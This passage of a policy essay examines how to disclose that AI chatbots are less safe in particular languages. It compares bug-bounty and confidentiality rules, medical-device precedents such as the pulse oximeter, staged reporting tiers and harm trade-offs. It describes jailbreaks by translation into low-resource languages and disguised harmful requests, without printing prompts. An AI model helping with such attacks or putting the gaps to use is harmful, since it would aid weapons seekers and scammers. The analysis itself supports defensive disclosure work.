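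The companies' reasons show how badly security rules fit protection gaps. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This makes sense when the user is an attacker, since someone who affects only his own session hasn't broken into anything. But when a chatbot tells a Hausa speaker the wrong dose of a medicine, the harm happens in the user's own session. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, which could rule out any gap that consists of a higher rate of bad answers.

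Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, surveyed the leading developers in August. Both look for jailbreaks themselves, so they have an interest in better terms, but they describe the developers' programs in detail. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also has an unpaid channel, open to anyone, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Finders who use it can tell other affected developers, and can publish after agreeing on the timing.

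None of these programs has a category for language gaps, so a finder has to use the closest one. The table combines the survey by Barton-Cooper and Gleave with the policies that Piao and colleagues and the FLARE-AI team examined. The last two columns are inferences from the programs' terms.

| Developer | Misuse gap | Protection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Possibly, for weapons or cyberattacks | Outside both jailbreak programs, but its policy invites reports on any safety concern |
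| OpenAI | Possibly, for weapons | One bad reply at a time, through a form for reporting content |
| Google | Outside its security bounty; feedback buttons in the product | Feedback buttons in the product |
| Meta | Outside its security program | Outside its security program |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A safety email address | The same address |

Even "possibly" may be an overstatement. The weapons programs are mainly for finding *universal* jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards on a wide range of requests. A model that gives unsafe answers to 4% of weapons requests in English and 8% in another language has a gap worth fixing, but translation wouldn't be a universal jailbreak. Bigger rewards don't solve this either. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had raised its top payment to that amount,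 but the FLARE-AI comparison lists the program as covering vulnerabilities, with safety incidents going to the separate content form.

Having an address for reports doesn't guarantee a response either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can block some whole classes of jailbreak with a few examples. Google's argument fairly describes the work of fixing a safety gap in Hausa, but that is a reason to allow more time, and the developer still has to hear about the gap before it can start.

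Confidentiality rules can leave someone who finds a weakness worse off than if the developer had no program. Participants in Anthropic's weapons program may not disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Keeping the prompts and answers secret is reasonable for weapons, but a permanent ban on saying that the weakness existed is much harder to defend, particularly for a company that will soon give other software makers 30 days before it publishes their serious flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline.

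### Which rules carry over

The software security practice of telling the developer privately before publishing applies almost unchanged to models that are less safe in particular languages. It gives the developer a chance to catch a faulty translation or a careless grader before a false alarm spreads, and it takes the finder little effort. If several models have the same weakness, the finder should tell their developers on the same day and give them the same deadline. Otherwise one company's announcement could expose another company's model.

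Disclosure of language gaps should also have a deadline, as in software security, because a developer can otherwise leave a gap in an unprofitable language for years. Like Project Zero's deadline, it should expire on a set date, so that nobody has to rule on whether the gap has closed. Its length should depend on the kind of gap. Waiting protects people by keeping attackers ignorant, but a protection gap has no attackers and is already hurting people. Its nearest equivalent in software is a flaw already under attack, so seven days is a better starting point than 90. The developer needs that time to check the result, and native speakers need it to write a warning. For a misuse gap, waiting does keep attackers ignorant, and slow repairs may justify more than the 30 days that software is moving toward.

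The public record is also worth copying, including the developer's right to reply and the practice of crediting the finder. That credit should extend to the native speakers who wrote and graded the questions. Each entry would need the model version and test date, and would have to stay open for later results because the gap may return in the next version.

Full publication at the deadline is the rule that fits misuse gaps worst. Project Zero can release the technical details of a bug because defenders can use them and a patch will eventually make them useless to attackers. With a misuse gap, the developer already has the test requests, and ordinary users don't need them. Some of the requests may still work long after the deadline, either after a partial repair or on another company's model.

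## What medicine does when a device works worse for one group

Software security has few rules for products that harm users without any attacker, but medicine has many because a faulty pacemaker or thermometer can harm a patient who uses it correctly. Medical device makers must report serious problems to a regulator, and patients often get a warning before there is a fix. The closest precedent for a language safety gap is the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen levels and tends to read too high on dark skin.

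### Who must report a problem, and who hears about it

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a maker has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if the same fault would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone next time. The deadline is five working days when the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker. The FDA publishes many of these reports in a database called MAUDE.

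Few patients would look there, so the FDA also issues safety communications, which describe a problem and advise patients and doctors what to do about it. The maker may also recall the device. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I covers devices with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers those that may cause temporary harm or have only a remote chance of causing serious harm, and Class III covers those that are unlikely to cause any harm. Users don't necessarily have to return a recalled device or stop using it, according to RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from an association of regulatory specialists.

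The European Union calls its reporting system *vigilance*. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a maker must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died or become unexpectedly and seriously ill, and within two if there is a serious threat to public health. When a maker acts to reduce the risk from devices already in use, it must send users a *field safety notice* without delay. The notice must explain the danger without understating it, tell users what to do, and appear in the official EU language or languages the country requires. A hospital in Berlin will get the notice in German, but a patient there who reads only Turkish may not understand it.

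None of these duties begins merely because a device works worse for one group. An oximeter that reads two points too high on a patient with dark skin hasn't broken, and a doctor who sees a normal number has no reason to file a report. A Ukrainian speaker who gets a poor reply in a crisis has no reason to complain either. EU makers must also report a significant rise in the frequency of less serious incidents, which is closer to what a language test measures. But they compare that frequency with what they expected, not between groups of patients.

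### Thirty years of evidence before a warning

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and calculates the oxygen level from how much of each the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can make the readings less accurate. *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, a commentary on the devices, traces signs of this inaccuracy to the 1970s and cites a 1987 study by Cecil and colleagues that found oximeters less accurate on darker skin.

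*Update on the management of acute respiratory failure* describes a study that Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin published in 1990 to find which oximeter reading doctors could safely aim for in patients on ventilators. The study included 54 patients, 29 of them Black and 25 white. A target of 92% ensured enough oxygen for 91.7% of the white patients but only 50% of the Black patients. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, Tobin and Jubran (2022) write that they had blamed calibration data drawn largely from white people and urged makers to collect more from Black patients. After 31 years they knew of no maker that had tried to correct its calculations. Outsiders couldn't correct them either, because makers treat them as trade secrets.

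Laboratory work later confirmed the problem. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high on healthy volunteers with dark skin, and later found that the error was greatest when oxygen saturation was below 80%, the range in which a missed warning is most dangerous.

In 2013 the FDA advised makers to include at least two people with dark skin in each test, or 15% of the participants if that was more. The agency has acknowledged that such tests are too small to detect a difference between groups. They can also hide one. Makers report a single figure for accuracy, the square root of the average squared error. Suppose this figure is 2 points for eight participants with light skin and 4 points for two with dark skin, and everyone gives the same number of readings. The device's overall figure is

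√(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 4²) ≈ 2.5

An oximeter whose error is twice as large on dark skin as on light skin can still have a reported overall error of 2 to 3 points, which is typical of recently cleared devices. A model's aggregate safety score for seven languages can likewise hide that it is less safe in one of them.

Many makers apparently didn't follow even this modest advice. According to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy, a team led by Johns Hopkins University researchers read the public summaries of oximeters that the FDA had cleared. They found references to testing on a range of skin tones in only a quarter of the summaries since 2016. Some companies may have done the test without mentioning it, but a hospital choosing an oximeter had no way to tell.

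### The 2020 study and the 2021 warning

During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors and patients relied on oximeters to decide who needed a hospital bed. In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood tests taken within 10 minutes. For readings between 92% and 96%, which seem acceptable, they counted how often the blood test showed a dangerously low true level, below 88%.

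| Patients | Low oxygen missed, Black patients | Low oxygen missed, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, January to July 2020 | 11.7% (88 of 749 readings) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014 to 2015 | 17.0% (160 of 939 readings) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

The oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large in two separate groups of patients. Sjoding told ACP Hospitalist (2022) that the average difference was only one or two percentage points, but that doctors often use fixed cutoffs to decide whether to treat or admit a patient. A small average difference can therefore put many more people on the wrong side of a cutoff. Similarly, a chatbot's answers could be nearly as good on average in one language as in another but leave out the crisis line number far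 more often.

The study had weaknesses. It relied on old hospital records, used race as a rough substitute for skin tone, and combined oximeters from different makers. Race can also be a misleading label for the people at risk. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* cites a study of Covid patients by Crooks and colleagues in which, at true oxygen levels of 85 to 89%, oximeters read 5.8% too high in Asian patients, 3.9% in Black patients and 2.4% in white patients. A warning addressed only to Black patients would have missed Asian patients, whose readings had the largest error.

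Better evidence came later. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same gap on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) tested five models that England's health service had used to monitor Covid patients at home. The researchers used an instrument to measure the skin tone of 903 intensive care patients and compared 11,018 oximeter readings with blood tests. HealthDay reported that all five models gave higher readings on darker skin.

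The FDA issued a warning before this evidence appeared, on February 19, 2021, about two months after Sjoding's study was published. US senators had asked it to review the devices, according to Healthcare Dive. No repair was available, and the devices stayed on sale. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeter Accuracy and Limitations* (2021) advised patients not to rely on an oximeter alone and to watch for symptoms such as bluish lips or shortness of breath. It advised doctors to treat a reading of 90% as anything from 86% to 94% and, where possible, to base decisions on trends instead of fixed cutoffs.

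The FDA also treated a serious and measurable shortfall as enough to justify a warning, even though no one had yet established that the error led to worse outcomes for Black patients than for white ones. In 2024, the review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* still judged the evidence on that question insufficient for firm conclusions, although it found that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients.

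But the warning's advice to patients left out the most important fact, that dark skin tends to make the reading too high. It only listed skin pigmentation alongside nail polish and cold fingers as things that can affect accuracy. CBS News' *Pulse oximeters may be inaccurate on people of color, FDA warns* called the warning a "toned-down version" of the research. A patient with dark skin and a reading of 93% needs to know that their true oxygen level may be lower.

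### What changed afterwards

The FDA's warning came 34 years after the 1987 study and 31 years after Jubran and Tobin's. In the meantime, anyone could read about the problem in medical journals, but patients don't read those journals, and device makers could ignore them.

Many doctors still don't know about the problem, so the warning didn't reach everyone who needed it. In a survey of 120 newborn-care specialists, 45% agreed that skin pigmentation biases oximeter readings, and fewer than half of those who knew about the bias could name its direction. Most respondents had not changed how they treat newborns with dark skin. The warning may still have helped, since the survey didn't measure what doctors knew before 2021.

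New rules have been slow to follow. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* lists expert meetings in November 2022 and February 2024, with a discussion paper between them. The agency missed its 2024 target for draft guidance, MedTech Dive reported, and published the draft on January 7, 2025. The draft recommends testing oximeters across the range of skin tones and putting a prominent statement on those that work comparably well for everyone. According to Undark (2025), makers of oximeters already on sale could submit test results, which the FDA would aim to review within 30 days, and the agency proposed publishing a list of the devices that passed.

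The draft is still not final. In October 2026 the FDA made the final version a second-tier priority for the year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The 2013 advice therefore remains in force almost six years after the warning.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) moved faster, publishing the standard *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) in April. It requires more participants with a wider range of skin tones, sets a tighter limit on error, makes testers calculate how much the error differs with pigmentation, and requires makers to disclose more. ISO standards are voluntary unless a regulator or buyer requires them.

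Better devices may now be arriving. In June 2026 Medtronic announced that the FDA had cleared an oximeter system designed to work more consistently across skin tones, and that it would go on sale in the following months. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that Philips received clearance in July for a new sensor with an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. Independent tests are still needed, because both claims come from the companies selling the devices, and a single figure for all skin tones can't show whether a gap remains.

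Publicity seems to have mattered, because makers apparently did little during the three decades when only specialists discussed the problem. But the new devices appeared more than five years after the warning, and Medtronic mentioned the new ISO standard and regulators' rising expectations in its announcement, so rules probably contributed a good deal too.

### When a warning could help an attacker

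Nobody can use an oximeter's error as a weapon, but a security flaw in a connected insulin pump is different. In guidance from 2016, which is not binding, the FDA asks makers to judge each flaw by how easily someone could exploit it and how much harm that could do to a patient. If the remaining danger is acceptably low, the risk is *controlled*, and the maker can usually fix the flaw in a routine update without reporting it. If the danger is unacceptable, the risk is *uncontrolled*, and the maker must report the flaw to the FDA. The agency does not intend to enforce this duty if the maker meets four conditions:

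- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries connected with the flaw.
- It tells customers about the flaw within 30 days of learning of it, and gives them a way to protect themselves in the meantime.
- It distributes a fix within 60 days.
- It belongs to a group through which companies share information about such flaws.

Customers may therefore hear about a flaw weeks before they get the fix. In one of the FDA's invented examples, a maker has no update ready, so it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their network and sends the patch later. The FDA considers a maker's response incomplete if it describes the danger without giving customers a way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

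In June 2019, the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain older MiniMed insulin pumps and make them deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic, the manufacturer, could not adequately patch the pumps, so it recalled them and offered replacements. It had identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using one, and the FDA knew of no confirmed injuries. The warning named the affected models, which could have helped an attacker choose a target. But an attacker would have had to get close to the patient, and each patient could remove the risk by changing pumps.

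Some misuse gaps resemble this case. If criminals could use a bank's own chatbot to write convincing scam messages in Khmer, the bank could add a filter once it knew about the problem. A developer following the FDA's timetable would tell the bank within 30 days, even if it hadn't finished retraining the model.

The FDA's guidance gives much less support for publishing that a model is less safe with weapons requests in a particular language. A translated request is easy to send and the harm could be catastrophic, so the FDA's method would probably rate the risk as uncontrolled. But the guidance assumes that the customers who receive a notice are the people in danger, or are looking after them, and can use it to reduce the danger. Speakers of the affected language can't disconnect anything to prevent a biological attack. Businesses that run chatbots on the model could add filters, but developers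 often have thousands of such customers, and an attacker may be able to become one by opening an account. Telling all of them which language is affected would be close to publishing it.

### How well the comparison holds

Protection gaps resemble the oximeter's error. Both affect a group that testers can identify, and testers can measure how much worse the product works for them. Users rely on a result that looks normal even when it is wrong. The case for a warning is stronger for chatbots in two respects. Some users can switch languages, whereas patients can't change their skin color. A chatbot can also show a notice to exactly the people who write in the affected language, while an oximeter can't detect who is wearing it.

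Unlike many medical devices, most chatbots reach users without a regulator's approval. The FDA plans to draft advice on generative AI in medical devices by September 2027, according to Taylor, but most chatbots are not sold as medical devices. Similarly, the FDA does not review oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, even though worried people used them during the pandemic. Its warning was still useful to them, because the advice to watch for symptoms applied regardless of who made the device. But without a regulator, nobody can require a chatbot developer to test its product or publish a warning, so the medical precedent is only a guide to what a responsible developer should do.

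A warning about a chatbot may also go out of date sooner than one about an oximeter. Hospitals keep oximeters for years, so a warning from 2021 could still help a patient in 2026. Developers may replace a chatbot's model within months, so they would need to test again after each major update and correct or withdraw the warning if the gap has changed. The FDA issued its warning two months after the study, a delay that would be tolerable for a chatbot, but developers would release many generations of models during the FDA's six years of work on new testing advice.

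Oximeters are also easier to check than language models. A blood test shows the true oxygen level, while people can disagree about whether a reply to someone in distress was safe. The FDA based its warning on stronger evidence than most language tests provide, a threefold difference in a dangerous error in two large groups of patients. A single test that found 12 unsafe answers in English and 24 in another language would be much weaker evidence. The developer should repeat such a test before warning the public, unless the failures are indisputable, such as a crisis reply with no number to call.

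Finally, patients often have a doctor or nurse who can explain a warning, while someone who confides in a chatbot may have nobody, so a clear notice in the user's own language matters more. The survey of newborn specialists suggests, though, that medical professionals pass on warnings less reliably than this comparison implies.

These differences affect how a developer should warn people about a protection gap, but the reason to warn them remains. The oximeter case strongly supports telling users about a serious, well-measured protection gap before a fix exists, and giving them a safer alternative. It is weaker evidence that a warning will get the product fixed, because makers took years and had new standards to meet. It offers almost no guidance on misuse gaps, because the FDA never had to weigh patients' need for the warning against its usefulness to criminals. The FDA does weigh the two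 in its cybersecurity rules, but those rules help mainly when the people warned can use the warning to stop the attack.

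## Choosing what to publish, to whom and when

There are many ways to disclose that a model is less safe in one language without releasing every prompt. Staged disclosure combines several of them so that people who can repair or avoid the gap hear about it early, while attackers learn little. Organizations that test models for dangerous biological knowledge or for resistance to attack already sort their results this way. They didn't design their rules for language gaps, but the rules show which details testers hold back and why.

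### Existing reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information from biological safety tests among three audiences. The public can see the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings, the study's limitations and a sample question with the dangerous details removed. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, also get the detailed methods and analysis and a full account of how an attack might unfold. Specific weaknesses and private test sets go only to those who need them to reduce the danger, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

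A specific weakness can be disclosed more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period (the brief suggests 12 months). Before then, trusted networks can be told that a model is exploitable, but not which model or how. The method is hard to withhold when the weakness is in a particular language, because anyone who learns which language it is also learns how to exploit the model.

The brief's advice on naming models is not entirely consistent. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, even if this adds some risk, because outside security experts can then help. But it advises against publishing that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. A tester who found such a weakness in a popular chatbot could cite the brief to justify either naming the model or not naming it. The brief also reports that some experts want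 more openness from developers who say their model lacks a dangerous ability. By the same reasoning, a developer that says its safeguards work in every language should support that claim by publishing its results for each language.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, faced similar decisions in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 24 harmful requests for each of 11 kinds of harm, first stated plainly and then disguised by known methods. Disguising the requests raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. MLCommons published an overall grade for each model and the results for each kind of harm averaged over all eight models. It withheld the disguised prompts, the exact methods and each model's results for each kind of harm, but approved auditors and researchers can examine them.

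They treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. They also asked whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, and whether the content has any lawful use. For weapons of mass killing, they expect to keep publishing only averages across models. For content that sexually exploits children, they plan to publish each model's results in future, even though such content has no lawful use, because child-safety experts said the results would be valuable to organizations that respond to this abuse. The decision therefore depended on who could put the results to good use as well as on how severe the harm was.

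For now they withhold each model's results for every kind of harm, even defamation, because they can't give reliable margins of error. They used few requests per harm, and their automated grader still makes too many mistakes. A researcher with 24 Hausa prompts about medicines has the same reason not to publish an exact rate, even though it would be useless to attackers.

Vij and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their joint test. They put the prompts online but kept the two models' results anonymous. Zhang and colleagues named the models and released their data, and their prompts came from a test set that was already public. Naming the models helps people choose a chatbot, and publishing the prompts lets other researchers repeat the test.

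Developers also report different details about the same kind of test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the others left out. A similar standard for reporting safety results by language would make omissions easier to notice.

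### Five options between silence and full release

| Option | What users get | What developers get | What attackers get | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language and harm, but keep test items private | A risk they can avoid | Public pressure, with the items sent privately | A language to try | Outsiders can't check the claim |
| List tested and untested languages | A warning where nobody has checked | A cheap disclosure and a reason to test more | A few hints | "Tested" may mean very little |
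| Give ranges or grades instead of exact rates | An easy comparison | Fewer disputes over small differences | A rough ranking | A wide range can hide a serious gap |
| Tell a regulator, safety institute or community body first | Help from institutions, and a later warning | Expert advice and time | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | The recipient may do nothing |
| Publish after a deadline | A warning by a known date | Time to repair | Information later, perhaps too late to use | Users remain exposed in the meantime |

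Testers who don't want to publish all their prompts can show them to an independent auditor, or publish some and keep the rest private. Maple and colleagues report that AILuminate, the general safety benchmark from MLCommons, has over 24,000 prompts for each language it supports, divided into a public practice set and a private set for the official test.

A list of tested languages is useful only if people see it. One of the two models in the joint test officially supported only English, though it could also answer in other languages. A Telugu speaker who gets a fluent reply has no reason to look up the official list, so the chatbot itself should show the notice. The list should also show what was left out, so that readers can at least ask why. On its page of French results, MLCommons names systems, including a preview version of Grok-3, that it left out because their providers had prohibited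 testing or asked it to omit the results.

Grades discourage readers from making too much of small differences. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), a model earns AILuminate's top grade if at least 99.9% of its answers are safe, and the lowest if it gives harmful answers at least three times as often as a reference model. A grade based on a reference model could hide a gap between languages. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts in English and 6% in Hausa, and a chatbot does so for 2% and 12%. The chatbot's rate is twice the reference model's in both languages, so it could get the same grade in both, even though it gives harmful answers six times as often in Hausa as in English. Grades for comparing languages need fixed limits, such as "under 2%" or "over 10%".

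*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that companies give sensitive results in full to a government safety institute, which would write a public summary for the system card. Readers could trust this summary more than the developer's because the institute has no product to sell. But the institute can only summarize what companies give it, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for leaving itself free to decide what to tell governments about dangerous models and for not committing to publish evaluation reports when it releases those models.

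Large developers already exchange some of this information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a March 2025 agreement under which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tell each other about weaknesses, including ways around safeguards. Recipients may use the information only to improve safety and security. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how companies used it unclear. Because the agreement covers only the most serious risks, companies could use it to share a warning about weapons requests, but probably not one about how a model replies in Ukrainian to people in crisis.

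Telling a community body first makes most sense for protection gaps. A crisis line, for example, can check whether the model's reply is dangerous, prepare for more calls and help write the warning. A small charity would be a poor choice to receive a list of requests that get a model to help with weapons, because it could do nothing with the list and might not be able to keep it secure.

### Who polices the delay

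A deadline has little force if the developer can extend it whenever it likes. An outside researcher can enforce one by publishing, but an employee or a contracted tester may need the developer's permission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for independent evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could publish nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report.

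Companies may be more willing to give evaluators access if the contract lets the company block the findings, so that the public learns only the review's purpose and dates. Publishing only those details could do harm, because people may take them as evidence that the safeguards passed. When METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the terms let OpenAI remove any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues want companies to be able to remove sensitive details, but not findings just because they are unfavorable. Under their proposal, evaluators would state whether the removals affect their conclusions, and could take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that failed, to the government.

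The contract for testing a model for language gaps should set a publication date before testing begins. Someone other than the developer should decide on any extension, give a reason and set a new date. A public register could record that a model's safety report is due on 1 June, without mentioning language. Everyone could then see when a report was overdue, and attackers would get no hint that it concerned language.

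Regulators and safety institutes can also delay, whether from caution, lack of staff or reluctance to embarrass a national company. They should have to meet the same dates. Longpre and colleagues, who compared 12 reporting systems, warn that collecting unrepaired flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. A longer delay gives attackers more time to steal them.

### Comparing the harm of silence and publication

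Publication's effect, good or bad, depends largely on how long the developer takes to repair the gap. A simple way to compare publication with silence is to multiply the daily harm by the number of days until repair in each case. The daily harm is the number of attacks plus the number of users harmed.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer under no public pressure takes 300 days to repair any gap. A misuse gap leads to 2 attacks a day while it is secret and 6 once it is public. A protection gap harms 3 users a day while it is secret and 1 once people know to avoid it.

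| Kind of gap | Daily harm in silence | Daily harm after publication | Total harm in silence | Publication is better if repair takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection gap only | 3 | 1 | 900 | 900 days |
| Misuse gap only | 2 | 6 | 600 | 100 days |
| Both | 5 | 7 | 1,500 | about 214 days |

For the gap of both kinds, staying silent causes a total harm of 5 × 300 = 1,500. Publishing causes a harm of 7 a day, so it does less harm if the repair takes fewer than 1,500 / 7 ≈ 214 days.

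Publishing the protection gap is better than withholding it, even if the repair then takes twice as long. Publishing the misuse gap triples the attacks, so it is worthwhile only if it also makes the repair more than three times as fast. That limit doesn't depend on the initial number of attacks, so it would still be 100 days if attacks rose from 200 a day to 600.

If publicity sped up language repairs as much as Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated that it sped up software patches, a repair that takes 300 days would take about 120. Publication would then lead to 120 units of harm for the protection gap and 840 for the gap of both kinds, both far less than silence would. For the misuse gap, publication would lead to 720 units, somewhat more than the 600 for silence.

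Staged disclosure can do better than either extreme. Suppose the developer warns users about both kinds of gap without telling attackers anything useful, so that attacks stay at 2 a day while harm to users falls to 1 a day. Even if the repair still takes 300 days, the total is 900 instead of 1,500. Full publication would do better only if it shortened the repair to less than about 129 days.

A deadline can help with the misuse gap. Suppose the finder reports the gap privately and publishes after 90 days, and the developer finishes the repair after 120. If the harm per day is 2 before publication and 6 after it, the total is 90 × 2 + 30 × 6 = 360. With immediate publication and the same repair time, the total would be 120 × 6 = 720.

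### What the comparison leaves out

Every harm counts equally in the totals, although a suicide is far worse than an insulting message. If a gap involves only attacks or only user harms, changing their weight doesn't change the limit, because the weight applies equally to silence and publication. For a gap that involves both, the limit falls from 214 days to about 113 if one attack is as bad as ten user harms, and rises to 600 if one user harm is as bad as ten attacks. People who agree on every prediction could therefore still disagree about publishing because they weigh the harms differently.

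One catastrophe can also outweigh everything else. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster as bad as a million ordinary harms adds 1,000 ordinary harms to the expected total, which is more than all the harm from keeping the misuse gap secret. Nobody can estimate such a chance accurately, so for weapons it makes more sense to consider the worst realistic outcome, as Maple and colleagues did, than to rely on daily averages.

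The numbers can also change. If attackers found the weak language on their own and attacks rose from 2 to 6 a day halfway through the 300 days, silence would lead to 1,200 attacks instead of 600. Publishing would then be better if the repair took less than 200 days. Warnings can also do harm that the comparison leaves out, for example when someone stops asking a chatbot useful medical questions.

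Repair time depends partly on what the finder does. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes the standard model of disclosure timing, in which a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret and the software's maker decides when to release a patch. A maker that expects the coordinator to enforce the deadline may start the repair before the flaw is published. If the coordinator always grants extensions, the maker has less reason to hurry.

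Finally, a total doesn't show who suffers the harm. Keeping the gap of both kinds secret exposes three users a day to harm, two of whom could have avoided it, so that other people face fewer attacks. Anyone who believes that users have a right to know about serious risks won't accept this just because the total is lower. Someone concerned mainly with the total can reply that the victims of the extra attacks didn't agree to them either. A warning that protects users without helping attackers avoids most of this conflict, so whoever finds a gap should look for such a warning before weighing users' right to know against the total harm.

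### Weak crisis responses

Suppose repeated tests show that a chatbot usually leaves out crisis line numbers in Ukrainian. The developer should add the missing numbers immediately and tell Ukrainian users in the chat that its crisis replies have been incomplete. It should also publish the failure rates for Ukrainian and English with the model version, and update them after the repair. An outside researcher should tell the developer and Ukrainian crisis lines on the same day, then publish about a week later. The researcher's report can name the chatbot and include the prompts and scoring rules, but it should omit real users' messages and replies that describe methods of self-harm. A health regulator could test several chatbots in Ukrainian, publish which ones passed, failed or remain untested, and warn doctors and schools.

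People can still disagree about how large a gap deserves a public warning. A missing telephone number is easy to verify, but graders may differ over whether a reply is too cold. One crisis worker might prefer a quiet three-day repair because a warning could discourage lonely people from using the chatbot for months, while another might object that someone could die during those three days.

### Weak refusal of weapons requests

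Suppose the model in the earlier case, which serves its ordinary users well but answers weapons requests in a language with 200,000 speakers, gives answers that would actually help someone make a biological weapon.

The developer should send the full results to a government safety institute and warn other developers privately. It can say publicly that its weapons safeguards are weaker in some languages and that it is working on a fix. Once independent testers have confirmed that the fix works, the developer can add how long the safeguards were weaker and how it fixed them, but it should never publish the test requests or the model's answers.

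An outside researcher should report the problem to the developer and the safety institute. If the researcher tested several models, a paper could give the general method, the number of languages and an average across the models. A researcher who tested only one model has no average to give, and may have to wait for the repair before publishing anything specific. A regulator with the necessary powers could order the developer to block biology questions in the affected language temporarily and set a deadline for a permanent repair. It could then publish whether the developer met the deadline.

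The hardest disagreement is over what to publish when the deadline passes without a repair. Naming the developer and mentioning a language gap would put pressure on the company, but attackers could then search for the language. Saying nothing would make the deadline meaningless. The regulator could announce that the developer had missed a deadline for repairing a serious safety flaw, without saying that the flaw involved language. Some would consider this too vague for voters to judge the company or the regulator. Others would accept that vagueness indefinitely if the model's answers could help someone kill thousands of people.

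### Fraud aimed at the language's own speakers

Suppose a model refuses to write English messages impersonating a bank but writes convincing ones in Khmer. The victims receive these messages without ever using the chatbot, so a warning about the fraud can name the language and the type of message but leave out the model. But a warning about a chatbot's replies to users in crisis is useless unless it names the chatbot.

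The developer should alert Cambodian banks and telephone companies at once, give them sample messages for their filters, and watch for accounts that request many similar messages. It can also help pay for a public warning in Khmer. An outside researcher should report the prompts to the developer, ask a local bank or consumer group to check the warning, and publish it within days. The researcher can publish the model's name and failure rates after the repair or at the deadline, leaving out messages that a criminal could copy. A financial regulator could issue the warning itself, since customers may trust it more than a foreign company, and later publish how many frauds people reported before and after the warning.

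Even this limited warning could attract foreign gangs to Khmer speakers. If scam attempts tripled, the warning would have to protect two-thirds of the people who would otherwise be fooled to keep the number of victims from rising. Some people would therefore tell only the banks, especially if a public warning might make customers distrust genuine messages. Others would object that the same model can probably also write false job offers and delivery notices, which would not pass through a bank's filters.
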